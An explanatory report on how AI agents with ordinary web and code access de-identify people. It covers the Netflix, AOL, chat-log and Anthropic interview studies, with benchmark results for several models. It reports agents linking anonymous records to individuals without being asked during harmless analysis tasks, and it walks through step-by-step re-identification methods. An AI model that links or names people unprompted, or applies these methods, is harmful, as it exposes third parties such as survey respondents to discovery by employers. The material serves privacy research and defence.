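# Inference attacks by AI agents using ordinary tool and web access

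## What an inference attack is and what an agent adds

In an inference attack, someone deduces protected information from data or answers they are allowed to see. For example, a hospital might publish patient records without names, and a stranger might compare them with a list of voters to work out which diagnosis belongs to whom. Computer scientists have studied these attacks for decades, mostly assuming that a specialist with purpose-built software would carry them out. By 2026, several research groups had used AI agents instead. An AI agent is a language model that chooses and runs tools (a search engine, a browser, a code interpreter, other apps) in a loop until it finishes a task.

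Ruth Calder, an invented electrician, fills in a survey on health at work. The researchers delete her name, address and phone number and publish her answers as record 4471. The record still contains her metropolitan area, her trade, the technical college she attended, her hobby of building radios, and a spell of depression that she has never mentioned to her employer. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, called such data de-identified and reserved the word "anonymous" for data that nobody can link back to a person with confidence. According to Garfinkel, Near and colleagues in *De-Identifying Government Datasets* (2023), data publishers thought for decades that removing identifying information was enough to make data anonymous, until research from the mid-1990s onward showed otherwise.

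Calder's trade, college and hobby are quasi-identifiers, details that don't identify anyone on their own but can narrow down who a person is when combined. Sweeney used the word for the whole combination, but it now commonly covers each detail as well. The candidate set is everyone who fits all the clues found so far. To shrink it, the attacker needs auxiliary data, which is outside information to compare with the protected data. For Calder, this might be a public register of licensed electricians, an alumni newsletter and the members' page of a radio club. Linkage is deciding that records in two sources, such as record 4471 and an entry in the licence register, belong to the same person. Re-identification is naming the real person behind the record, at which point Calder's employer could learn about the depression.

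Linkage can harm people even when it doesn't reveal their names. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, guidance from Britain's data-protection regulator, treats people as identifiable if someone can single them out and act on them, even without knowing their names. Some inference attacks don't re-identify anyone. In one of the ICO's examples, the homeowner's identity is already known, and a third party infers from the house's public purchase price of £500,000 that the owner earns around £100,000 a year.

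### Narrowing the field

Suppose record 4471 could belong to anyone in a country of 330 million, and Calder's metropolitan area has 2.5 million people. Assume 1 person in 500 is an electrician, 1 in 200 went to her college and 1 in 50 builds radios. The attacker narrows the candidates to people in the metropolitan area, then divides their number by 500, 200 and 50 in turn.

| Clue | Share who fit | People left | Bits gained | Bits still needed |
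|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 330,000,000 | – | 28.3 |
| Metropolitan area | 1 in 132 | 2,500,000 | 7.0 | 21.3 |
| Occupation | 1 in 500 | 5,000 | 9.0 | 12.3 |
| College | 1 in 200 | 25 | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| Hobby | 1 in 50 | 0.5 | 5.6 | −1.0 |

The last two columns express the same division in bits. Each bit halves the number of possible people, and a fact that is true of a random person with probability p provides −log₂ p bits. The digital-rights group EFF uses this formula in a primer on identifiability and calculates that identifying one person out of everyone on Earth takes just under 33 bits. Bits are convenient because you can add them instead of multiplying the shares. Calder's four clues add up to 29.3 bits, one more than the 28.3 needed to pick one person out of 330 million.

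Calder fits her own record, so the figure of half a person is better read as the average number of other people who fit it by coincidence. If such coincidences occur at random, she is the only match about 61% of the time, and an attacker who picks randomly among the matches names her about 79% of the time.

All of this assumes that the clues are independent, meaning that knowing one does not change the odds of the next. Calder's clues are not independent, because technical colleges train electricians, and electricians are more likely than most people to build radios. If her college trained 1 in 5 of the area's electricians, the college clue would cut the 5,000 candidates to 1,000 rather than 25, and would be worth 2.3 bits. If 1 in 10 of those electricians built radios, the four facts would leave 100 candidates, rather than the one plausible person they would leave if they were independent.

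The remedy is to compute each new clue's probability given the clues already known. EFF uses star signs as an example. Learning that a stranger is a Capricorn provides 3.58 bits of information, but only 1.63 bits if the person is known to have been born in December, and none if their birthday is already known. Dependence can also make a person easier to identify, when the details in their record seldom occur together. Sweeney describes a Chicago ZIP code that consisted mainly of a retirement community and had fewer than 12 residents under 65. In the 1990s, a 1954 birth date was unremarkable in the United States as a whole but almost enough to identify someone in that ZIP code. She concluded that the frequencies of single details do not in general predict the frequency of a combination, so combinations have to be counted directly.

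Using the 1990 census, Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, sex and full date of birth likely made 87% of Americans unique (216 million of 248 million). That figure is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, recomputed it as 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000, but could not explain the gap because he lacked details of Sweeney's method. Both researchers' figures are lower than simply adding up the bits of information in each fact would suggest. Cook, in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, calculates 29.7 bits for the three facts together, in theory enough to distinguish everyone in the country. But similar people cluster together, in college towns for instance, which makes some of them harder to single out. With only the year of birth instead of the full date, Golle's 63% drops to 0.2%.

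Movements are even more distinctive. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) studied fifteen months of phone location data on 1.5 million people and found that four points, each giving the hour and the area around an antenna, were enough to single out 95% of them. Critics replied that such numbers come from small datasets. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) estimated that four points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million, with a proven lower bound of 22%.

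To name the person behind a record, an attacker needs the record's details to be unique and an outside source that lists the same details next to a name. Sweeney used the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which she bought for twenty dollars on two diskettes. It listed 54,805 voters, and there were 365,000 possible combinations of sex, ZIP code and birth date.

### Practical obscurity

Twenty dollars is a low barrier, yet most pseudonymous accounts and de-identified records were never attacked. Practical obscurity is the protection information has because finding and combining it takes too much effort. The phrase entered American law in 1989, in a Supreme Court case about journalists' request to the FBI for one man's rap sheet, a summary of arrests and convictions. Although most of the entries were already public somewhere, the Court let the FBI refuse. Its opinion, reproduced on the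 legal website FindLaw, described a "vast difference" between records that a diligent search of courthouses, archives and police stations might turn up and a computerised summary held in one place. In *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989), the U.S. Department of Justice told federal agencies to apply the principle generally, so that limited public availability would not end a fact's protection.

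Hartzog and Selinger (2013), in *Obscurity*, define obscurity as the idea that information is to some extent safe when it is hard to obtain or understand. They concede that competent and determined searchers still succeed, while less committed ones give up. They also point out that much of the harm from losing obscurity will be accidental, since a well-meant search can assemble a profile as easily as a hostile one.

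Re-identification used to take both skill and labour. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) says that the well-known attacks, such as the 2008 matching of anonymous Netflix film ratings to public profiles, required domain expertise, tailored algorithms and manual corroboration. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account of why throwaway forum accounts stayed anonymous for so long. An attacker needed either data already arranged in matching tables or a skilled investigator, and people reserved investigators for valuable targets. The paper argues that language models have ended practical obscurity for pseudonymous users because they make an investigation take much less effort, not because they see signals that a good investigator would miss.

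That claim matters legally because it is about the resources an attack needs. Under the test that the ICO applies, data counts as anonymous only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the people in it, given the money and time required and the technology available. The fewer resources a method needs, the more seriously an organisation has to take it. An anonymous dataset can therefore become personal data even if its contents stay the same.

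### The agent's loop

*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) describes how an agent generally works in a loop, where the model reasons about a goal, chooses an action, observes the outcome and repeats. For record 4471, the loop would run roughly as follows.

1. Read. The agent goes through the record and lists the clues, including implied ones. A remark about an apprenticeship during the 2008 financial crisis suggests an age.
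2. Guess. It forms a hypothesis about who might fit, or at least about where such people leave traces.
3. Search. It queries the licence register, opens the alumni newsletter and looks for radio clubs in the area.
4. Compare. It checks each candidate against every clue, including the clues that played no part in finding the candidate.
5. Revise. One electrician turns out to have qualified in 1991 and drops out. If nobody is left, the agent has to doubt a clue; perhaps the city in the record is where Calder works and she lives outside it.
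6. Stop. The agent names a person, names nobody, or exhausts its query budget, which is the number of searches, tool calls or database questions that it can afford or is allowed.

The arithmetic in the table leaves out the fifth step. Narrowing 330 million people down by a series of shares works only if every clue is true, because a single false clue permanently removes the right person from the candidate set. A human investigator backtracks when a line of inquiry fails, but a fixed matching program does so only where its programmer foresaw the need.

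Ko and colleagues write the task as a function, Π: (D_anon, D_aux) → (î, E). It takes the anonymised material and the auxiliary data, and returns a hypothesis î about one person's identity and the evidence E for it. In some attacks, D_aux is a fixed table that the attacker already holds. In others, such as Calder's case, the agent starts with no auxiliary data and collects it from the web. Ko and colleagues contrast this task with predicting traits such as location or gender from a person's writing, which language models could already do. A trait is one row in the narrowing table, whereas the agent has to produce the rows, find the candidates and defend a single name. Ko and colleagues warn that it may do so unasked, as a by-product of a harmless assignment.

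Ordinary access means what any member of the public could have: web search, opening public pages, running code on files the attacker lawfully holds, consulting public registers (including those that charge a small fee), and using apps and programming interfaces open to any user. It excludes using stolen credentials, deceiving a person or a service into handing over data, and exploiting software flaws. British regulators have long drawn nearly the same line for humans, using a test that imagines a "motivated intruder". The law firm Pinsent Masons summarises this intruder as reasonably competent and equipped with the internet, libraries and public documents. The Data Brief's *De-anonymisation* (2021), a legal bulletin, adds that the intruder has no special hacking skills and no penchant for burglary or surveillance. An agent with ordinary access is in effect a motivated intruder that someone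 can copy and run a thousand times.

A larger literature deals with attacks on agents, in which the agent or its owner is the victim. An assistant that reads its user's mail and files can leak them through the queries it sends, the notes it stores or its final answer. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and the agent follows them and passes on what it has access to. Lahjouji and Colaco survey these risks. In an inference attack by an agent, the victim is usually a third party who has never used the agent. Access controls on the user's own data don't protect someone in that position, such as Ruth Calder. The attack can also succeed when every page the agent opens is public and every tool works as its makers intended.

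### Precision, recall and abstention

An attacker who names people will name some of them wrongly, so a count of successes means little alone. Precision is the share of the attacker's named guesses that are correct. Recall is the share of all targets that the attacker names correctly. Abstention is the choice to name nobody because the evidence is too weak. Here are three invented attackers, each with 100 targets:

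| Attacker's rule | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always name someone | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Name good matches only | 45 | 5 | 50 | 90% | 45% |
| Name near-certain matches only | 10 | 0 | 90 | 100% | 10% |

By abstaining on half of the targets, the second attacker gives up 5 correct names and avoids 45 wrong ones. Those wrong names matter beyond the score, because each belongs to a real person who now has somebody else's record attached to them. Lermen and colleagues offer a real instance. They gave an agent edited profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities they already knew. It named 251 people, 226 of them correctly, for a precision of 90% and a recall of 67%. (They also report 86 abstentions, which leaves one user unaccounted for.)

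Both measures depend on the test as much as on the attacker. A larger pool of candidates makes every match harder, and precision also falls when many targets have no match. Suppose the second attacker in the table faces 1,000 records, and only 100 belong to people who appear in the auxiliary data. Among those 100, the attacker gets 45 right and 5 wrong, as before. If the attacker also names somebody for 5% of the other 900, that adds 45 wrong names, and precision falls from 90% to 47%. In most of their experiments on matching profiles against a fixed pool, Lermen and colleagues assume that every target has a match, which they describe as the best case for the attacker.

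## Matching anonymous records: film ratings, search logs and customer tables

In the simplest inference attacks, the attacker already has two sets of records and only has to work out which rows belong to the same person. The best-known case began in October 2006, when Netflix, then a DVD rental service, offered $1 million for a better way of recommending films. It published 100,480,507 ratings by 480,189 subscribers for contestants to use, showing only the film, star rating and date for each. Netflix told customers that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably find themselves in the data, because it was a small and slightly altered sample.

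Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that someone who knew a few of a subscriber's film ratings could usually find that person's record and learn everything else the subscriber had rated. They suggested that a subscriber might reveal enough by chatting about films with a colleague.

### How the 2008 attack scores a match

The attack scores every record by how well it fits what the attacker knows. Rare films count for more than popular ones, because so many people have seen the popular ones. Stars and dates don't have to match exactly, but a record earns fewer points as the difference grows. The score is

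Score = Σ w(i) × [ e^(−|ρ(i) − ρ′(i)| / 1.5) + e^(−|d(i) − d′(i)| / 30) ], where w(i) = 1 / log n(i).

The sum runs over the films the attacker knows about, and n(i) is the number of subscribers who rated film i. The attacker believes that the target gave the film ρ(i) stars on date d(i), while the candidate record shows ρ′(i) stars on date d′(i). An exact match on both earns the film's full weight twice, and a film that the candidate never rated earns nothing. (The paper prints the exponents as plain differences, without the minus signs and absolute values. This must be a slip, since a candidate who gave too few stars would then outscore an exact match.)

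Suppose an attacker knows three of a subscriber's ratings, and two records come closest. The numbers are invented, and the weights use natural logarithms.

| Film | Subscribers who rated it | Weight | Record A | Points | Record B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockbuster | 100,000 | 0.087 | 1 star and 3 days off | 0.123 | Same stars, 6 days off | 0.158 |
| Lesser-known film | 5,000 | 0.117 | Same stars, 14 days off | 0.191 | Same stars, 12 days off | 0.196 |
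| Obscure film | 50 | 0.256 | Same stars, 3 days off | 0.487 | Not rated | 0 |
| Total | | | | 0.801 | | 0.354 |

Record A wins, although B fits the two better-known films slightly better. The obscure film has almost three times the weight of the blockbuster.

The attacker names the best-scoring record only if it beats the second-best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. If the standard deviation here is 0.03, A leads B by 14.9 standard deviations and passes. If the attacker had known only the first two films, B would have led by 0.04, or 1.3 standard deviations, and the attacker would have named nobody instead of the wrong person.

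On the full dataset, the method singled out 99% of records from eight ratings, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were up to 14 days off. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. For the other 32%, the attacker still needed about 3 bits of information, down from 19 at the start, which is equivalent to choosing among about eight equally likely candidates. Narayanan and Shmatikov also deleted each target's record and reran the attack, and the method usually reported that the target was missing. This matters for precision because Netflix had published only a fraction of its subscribers' records, so many possible targets were not in the dataset.

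They also proved, for a simpler version in which every clue has to match, why so few clues suffice. Suppose a wrong record fits any one clue with a probability of at most 1 − δ. It then fits all m clues with a probability of at most (1 − δ)^m. Among N records, the chance that at least one wrong record fits is at most N(1 − δ)^m. To keep that chance below ε, the attacker needs

m ≥ log(N/ε) / log(1/(1 − δ)).

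The number of clues needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of people. An attacker who accepts a 1% risk of a false match needs only 60% more clues for a million records than for a thousand.

The researchers compared the data with the public profiles of a few dozen users of IMDb, a film website, to put names to records. They found strong matches for two users, whose records were 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the next-best candidates. They couldn't confirm the matches with certainty, and they kept the sample small to respect IMDb's terms of service, so the test doesn't show what share of IMDb users an attacker could find. One matched user's full record appeared to reveal political views that his public ratings did not.

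In *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets: a decade later* (2019), Narayanan and Shmatikov said the main lesson was that attackers no longer needed demographic details such as age or ZIP code. By then, researchers had used similar attacks on card payments, browsing histories and programmers' coding style. But each attack still took expert work. In the conference version of their Netflix paper, *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (2008), Narayanan and Shmatikov noted that an attacker would have to find the right settings for each new dataset by trial and error.

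### Repeating the Netflix attack with agents

Ko and colleagues tested whether an agent could do this expert work. They drew 1,000 random subscribers from the Netflix data and, for each one, made a file containing two, four, six or eight of that person's ratings. They then added noise, changing each rating by one star half of the time and moving the dates by up to 14 or 21 days. The agent had to find the record that each file came from. It could read the files and run code but had no web access. Its instructions, in ordinary English, were to compare the films, the dates and the general pattern of ratings, and they included no formula.

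The researchers repeated the test on three random samples of 1,000 subscribers and ran a version of the 2008 method on the same data. The table shows how often each method found the right record. The ranges for the 2008 method cover date tolerances of 14 and 21 days.

| Attacker | 2 ratings known | 4 ratings | 6 ratings | 8 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 method | 56.0–60.2% | 90.5–91.8% | 96.7–97.1% | 98.3–98.8% |
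| Claude 4.5 | 53.3% | 64.5% | 93.1% | 97.3% |
| GPT-5 | 79.2% | 94.8% | 97.4% | 99.0% |

With six or eight ratings, the 2008 method, GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025) and Claude 4.5 (Anthropic, 2025) do about equally well, because almost any sensible comparison finds the right record. With fewer ratings, GPT-5 does best. Claude 4.5 does much worse than the 2008 method with four ratings and slightly worse with two, where its results also vary widely.

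Since the agents couldn't search the web, GPT-5's results must come from its skill at analysing the files. Attackers' need for that skill used to help protect such data. With a good enough model, an attacker no longer needs to design and tune a scoring formula. Claude 4.5's results show that in 2025 this still depended heavily on the choice of model.

However, the agents didn't have to invent the approach. The instructions told them what to compare, and their training data very probably included descriptions of the 2008 attack, which had been public for 17 years. The task was also easier than the original. Picking one person out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, compared with 19 for the full dataset. Every target was in the pool and abstaining counted as a failure, so an agent lost nothing by guessing. This scoring puts any method that names nobody when two records score alike,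 as the 2008 one does, at a disadvantage, and it could explain part of GPT-5's lead with two ratings.

Ko and colleagues say GPT-5 reconstructed 792 of 1,000 identities, but the agents answered with record numbers, not names, so this is linkage rather than re-identification.

### Search logs

Search logs can lead to a name more directly, because people search for their own towns, jobs and hobbies. In 2006 the internet company AOL released its users' search histories for research, with names removed. Investigators soon identified people by hand, narrowing down the candidates and checking clues against public sources. After a public outcry, AOL's chief technology officer resigned and the company fired a whole research team. In *Why "Anonymous" Data Sometimes Isn't*, Schneier found this sad because the release had been valuable to researchers.

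Ko and colleagues gave 40 selected AOL search histories to an agent with web access. They had used a language model to screen out histories that contained the searcher's name and to judge whether the remaining clues could plausibly point to one person. The agent read each history, formed a rough profile of the searcher, such as their profession, location and way of life, and then searched the web for people who fit it. In 10 cases, it named someone and public evidence corroborated the identification.

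Ko and colleagues report only the count, not a 25% success rate. They chose the 40 histories, so the result is weak evidence about AOL users in general. The released data also doesn't reveal who the users were, so nobody can tell how many of the 40 were identifiable or whether some of the uncorroborated names were right. Precision is just as uncertain, because the count leaves out wrong names. Corroboration means only that public information fit the searches, not that AOL's records or the searcher confirmed the name. The age of the logs probably made the task harder, as many web pages from 2006 have since disappeared.

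The 10 names show that an agent can go from raw searches to a specific person without a prepared table to match against, but not how much the model's reasoning and the web each contributed. *AgentDoxx*, an October 2026 paper that cites this work, says that no earlier study had systematically measured what web search adds.

### Customer tables and linkage nobody asked for

In the Netflix and AOL tests, the researchers asked the agent to find someone. To test whether agents would also link anonymous records to people during ordinary office work, they built a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) called InferLink. Each task includes two invented tables of 10 records. One table identifies people, for example by customer number, and the other is anonymous. Exactly one person appears in both.

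The two tables in each pair have no identifying column in common, but they share five others. Three are broad, such as the kind of product someone buys, and two are distinctive enough to single someone out, such as an unusual number of refunds. Each table also has four columns that the other lacks. In a third of the pairs, the shared columns describe personal traits and habits. In another third they describe places and times, such as when someone starts work or enters a restricted area, and the rest mix both kinds.

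The agent is given the same tables with three different requests. In one example, a shop has a file of customers' purchases and a file of anonymous product reviewers. The harmless request is to find out whether people who write more reviews also spend more over time. A more pointed request is to look for any customer who appears in both files. The most direct request gives a customer number and asks for that person's anonymous reviews. There are 20 pairs of tables for each of three kinds of clue, and three requests for each pair, for a total of 180 tasks.

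Ko and colleagues counted a task as a successful linkage if the agent identified the shared person at any point in the conversation. The table below shows averages, with ranges across the three kinds of clue in brackets. OpenAI's o4-mini is a smaller model.

| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless analysis | 40% (25–50%) | 13% (0–25%) | 77% (70–80%) |
| Find anyone who is in both tables | 48% (40–65%) | 85% (80–90%) | 92% (85–100%) |
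| Find a particular customer | 72% (60–80%) | 85% (65–95%) | 98% (95–100%) |

Random guessing would find a particular customer's record 10% of the time and the right pair of records 1% of the time, so the agents were clearly using the clues. They seldom refused. The main exception was GPT-5, which refused a quarter of the requests to find a particular customer from places and times. Ko and colleagues suspect that the model treated these requests as surveillance but treated matching someone on shopping habits as routine analysis.

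The top row is the most important, because nobody had asked the agent to identify anyone. A manager who asks an innocent question about spending could get an answer that links a customer to their anonymous reviews. Ko and colleagues call this a silent risk and describe it as a by-product of the agent's helpfulness. The common safeguard of refusing suspicious requests doesn't prevent it, because these requests are harmless, and the agents refused none of them.

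One could object that the tasks invite the linking. The designers kept only scenarios in which the question needs both tables and neither is enough alone. If spending is in one file and reviewing in the other, a natural first step is to work out which rows belong together. But GPT-5's results weaken this objection. It completed 82% to 92% of the harmless tasks, depending on the kind of clue, and linked someone in at most a quarter of them. Claude 4.5 completed 92% to 100%. So the work was usually possible without linking anyone, although the researchers measured only whether the agent finished the task, and linking may have made some answers better. (An added privacy instruction cut the linking sharply, at some cost to the work.)

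The tables are too small and tidy to show how often this would happen in a real company. Each percentage for a single kind of clue comes from only 20 tasks, so Claude 4.5's 80% is compatible with a true rate of about 58% to 92%, and GPT-5's 0% with a true rate of up to about 16%. More importantly, the designers made sure that one person appeared in both tables and that distinctive details identified that person. Among 100,000 real customers, many people might share the same unusual number of refunds, and the person might not be in the other file at all. Ko and colleagues left the case of near-identical people to future work.

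Larger files wouldn't necessarily stop an agent that set out to match people, since GPT-5 handled 1,000 film-rating histories well. InferLink doesn't show whether an agent would start matching unasked when the right pair isn't obvious at a glance. It does show that some agents link people without being told to, and that models differ greatly in how often they do it.

### Chat logs

Conversations with AI assistants may reveal more than search logs, because the assistant asks questions. Someone who searches for "knee pain" reveals little, but if an assistant asks how the injury happened, the person may add when, where and during which sport. Ko and colleagues therefore also tested real conversations, using redacted research interviews and a set of ChatGPT logs.

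The logs contained 1,916 sessions from the researchers' own group, which had at most 12 users. GPT-5 selected 30 conversations with private content, excluding those mostly about debugging code or correcting grammar. The researchers replaced names, email addresses and file paths with placeholders. They then gave all 30 conversations at once to an agent that used Google's Gemini and had web access, so that it could combine clues from different sessions.

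The agent started with hints about location and employer, which left a broad set of candidates, and narrowed them down by role and research topic. References to publications left only a few people. The agent then compared the timing of events in the chats with public career histories and named one person. For most of the other conversations, it could only narrow the candidates to a broad group.

The researchers confirmed that the person the agent named belonged to their group. This is a better check than in the AOL test, but it's incomplete because they didn't know which member had written which session. If the agent had named a colleague of the real author, the colleague would also have passed. The targets were also unusually easy to trace because researchers publish papers under their own names and often post their career histories online. This gave the agent more to compare the chats with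 than it would have for most people.

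## Naming people in redacted interviews

The chat logs came from a dozen people at most. On 4 December 2025, the AI company Anthropic (2025) released a much larger set of real conversations, 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work. It had recruited 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 creative professionals and 125 scientists through crowdwork platforms. Its model Claude interviewed each of them for about 10 to 15 minutes and adapted its questions to their answers. According to Ko and colleagues, the scientists' transcripts no longer contain names, advisers or publication titles but still include technical descriptions, details of how people work and hints about their roles.

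The first attack was by Tianshi Li, a computer scientist, who had her first results within a day of the interviews' release, according to Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026). Li reports in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) that she matched six of the scientists' interviews to specific published works.

Anthropic replied to Li that participants had agreed to the public release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them to leave out identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li counters that participants may still have expected anonymity. She cites an assurance in the workforce interviews that nothing people shared would be personally attributed to them, although her attack concerned the scientists' interviews. A match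 can harm even participants who consented, because some scientists doubted their own technical skills, criticised collaborators or described uses of AI that an employer or journal might forbid. Anthropic may publish de-identified responses from sessions after 23 March 2026, under its privacy notice for those sessions and in line with the choices participants make during them.

### From a project to a name

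Claude asked each scientist to describe a recent research project, from the first idea to the final output. The answer is a strong quasi-identifier because few teams study the same narrow question with the same methods. As with the chat logs, the scientists' publications provide the auxiliary data.

Suppose a soil scientist says that she measured how road salt changes the fungi beside motorways, that her first method failed, and that her team later released a reference collection of samples. The attack would go roughly like this.

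1. Screen. The attacker keeps only interviews that seem to describe published work. Li used a language model for this.
2. Extract. The agent lists distinctive details, such as methods, equipment, the make-up of the team and the order of events.
3. Search. It looks for publications that combine those details. Many papers deal with road salt, but perhaps only three deal with road salt and fungi and also mention a reference collection.
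4. Compare. It checks each paper against the rest of the interview. One appeared before the scientist says she started, so it drops out.
5. Choose an author. The remaining paper has five authors, so the agent still needs 2.3 bits. If the scientist said that she did the laboratory work and that her supervisor suggested the idea, the supervisor drops out too.

A thesis has only one author, so the agent can skip the last step. Some of Li's six matches were theses or dissertations. When a paper has many authors, the agent may only be able to narrow the interviewee down to a short list.

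Ko and colleagues describe a real case in which an unusual analysis method and a remark about releasing a reference resource led the agent to matching abstracts. The roles of the abstracts' authors then pointed to one person. In another case, the interviewee's research philosophy appeared in nearly the same words on a public scholar profile. Lermen and colleagues published an example with altered details. According to The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes*, the clues included British English, and the agent checked its candidate against preprints, a university profile and a code repository.

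In several of Li's cases, it took Claude's follow-up questions to draw out the details that made the project recognisable.

### Five counts from one dataset

Li's screening left 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists. For each, an agent proposed matching publications and rated its confidence in them from "very low" to "very high", with reasons for and against. Li repeated the search until no new "very high" candidates appeared. Seven interviews had a candidate with that rating, and Li accepted six of the matches after reading the transcripts and papers. The seventh interview was probably about a project still under review, but the agent had found earlier papers by mostly the same authors. That interview could become much easier to match once the project's paper is published.

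Lermen and colleagues selected 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. Their agent named 11 people and refused or abstained in the other 22 cases. The researchers judged nine names correct and rejected two because the transcripts contradicted the named people's academic profiles. That is a precision of 82%, but with only 11 names the true figure could be between about 48% and 98%. They report 50% more matches than Li, but they also attacked more interviews, and their success rate of 27% is close to Li's 25%.

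Ko and colleagues confirmed six cases among the scientists and, as with the AOL logs, report only the count.

Two later projects covered all 1,250 interviews. In *AgentDoxx*, Jianing Wen and Tianshi Li first asked an agent to identify every interviewee. It returned a high-confidence candidate for 124 interviews, but in 60 cases the candidate was the Anthropic dataset, which the agent had found online. Three more were businesses, which left 61 named individuals. A second run on the 60 dataset cases produced 11 more. Wen and Li then repeated the search up to four times for each of these 72 interviews. They accepted a match only if the same person appeared in at least three of the four runs, at least twice with high confidence. Forty-two interviews passed. One more match came from a version of the attack that never stated identification as the goal, for a total of 43.

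The other project, *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026), needed identifiable transcripts to test defences. It kept 53, including some where the evidence pointed only to a small group, such as one paper's co-authors.

| Attempt | Interviews attacked | Matches | Share | What counted as a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists | 6 | 25% | A publication, sometimes also a person |
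| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists | 9 | 27% | A person |
| Ko and colleagues | Scientists, number not given | 6 | – | A person |
| *AgentDoxx* | All 1,250 | 43 | 3.4% | The same person in repeated runs |
| Li and colleagues | All 1,250 | 53 | 4.2% | A person or a small group |

The percentages seem to conflict mainly because their denominators differ. Li's six matches are 25% of the interviews she attacked, 4.8% of the scientists and 0.5% of the whole release. The 25% figure is the relevant one for a scientist who described a published project, but 3.4% is a better guide for a participant picked at random.

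These counts are uncertain because no participant has confirmed a match and the researchers had no list of the real names. They could check only whether a person's public record fit the interview, as in the AOL test. Repeating the search removes names that turn up by chance, but not a wrong person whose web page fits best, since the agent may find that page every time.

The counts also can't be added together, because the three groups that studied the scientists had to keep the identities secret. Even Ko and colleagues can't tell whether their six are the same as Li's. If every match is right, the three groups together found between nine and 21 different scientists.

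Someone who holds the original data can check whether a suspected match is correct. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026), researchers tried to re-identify people in a sample of Google searches, and Google's team checked the suspected matches, which gave a confirmed re-identification rate of 0.094%. The interview studies had no comparable check, and this rate is a poor guide to them because interviews contain far more detail.

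### Interviews with known answers

To get around this problem, Wen and Li built AgentDoxx, a set of 822 synthetic interviews, each based on a real person whose identity the researchers know. They found these people on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where users introduce themselves and answer questions, often with links to their own websites. One language model collected facts about each person from the linked pages, and another wrote an interview about AI at work in which the person's answers used those facts. The eight main questions came from real Anthropic workforce interviews. Two models checked the results for contradictions and exposed identifiers, and the researchers reviewed every flagged interview and removed names.

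To test whether the synthetic interviews were realistic, 30 people each judged ten transcripts drawn from 50 real and 50 synthetic ones. They were right 49.3% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. They judged 69% of the real interviews and 70% of the synthetic ones to be real. This suggests that the synthetic interviews are convincing in style, but it doesn't show that real interviewees reveal as many traceable facts.

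Wen and Li tested 15 model configurations, meaning a model with a particular reasoning setting and with or without web search. Eleven could search, up to ten times per interview. The instructions openly asked for the interviewee's identity, and the researchers blocked results from r/IAmA so that the agents couldn't simply find the original posts. (They also tested defences, including masking, false details and privacy instructions.)

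The five best configurations named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. Two of them used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can download and run. Of the other three, two used different Gemini models from Google and one used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting.

These figures overstate the attacker's success in two ways. An agent could offer several names, and the scoring counted its answer as correct if any of them was right. DeepSeek-V4 Flash, another open-weight model, offered about 2.5 names per interview on average. The scoring also accepted similar spellings, so loosely that "Anna Jones" would match "Anna Johnson". Such coincidences are probably rare, so the multiple guesses matter more. The figures are best read as recall with repeated guesses allowed, and an attacker couldn't use them to tell which name to believe.

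### What search adds to memory

An agent can identify an interviewee without searching the web. During training, a language model learns facts about people who appear often in public text, and a description may be enough for it to recall one of them. Wen and Li measured this by running four models with search switched off. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash still named the right person in 15% to 28% of the interviews. GPT-4.1 Mini, an older and smaller model, did so in 2.8%.

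When the agent can search, the order of events shows where a name probably came from. If the agent searched for the right name before any result had shown it, the name must have come from the model's memory or reasoning, and the search only confirmed it. Wen and Li call this corroboration. They call it discovery if the name appeared in a result before the agent searched for it. They reran both groups of interviews without search to test the distinction.

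| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Corroboration, share of all interviews | 22.4% | 20.9% |
| Of these, still correct without search | 81% | 80% |
| Discovery, share of all interviews | 19.1% | 20.8% |
| Of these, still correct without search | 25% | 18% |

The reruns without web access support the distinction between corroboration and discovery. Both models still got about four-fifths of the corroboration cases right, but at most a quarter of the discovery cases. Removing the relevant web pages would therefore leave these two models with roughly half of their successes. For the Gemini models and GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest setting, discovery was three to five times as common as corroboration, so they depended much more on the web to reach a similar score.

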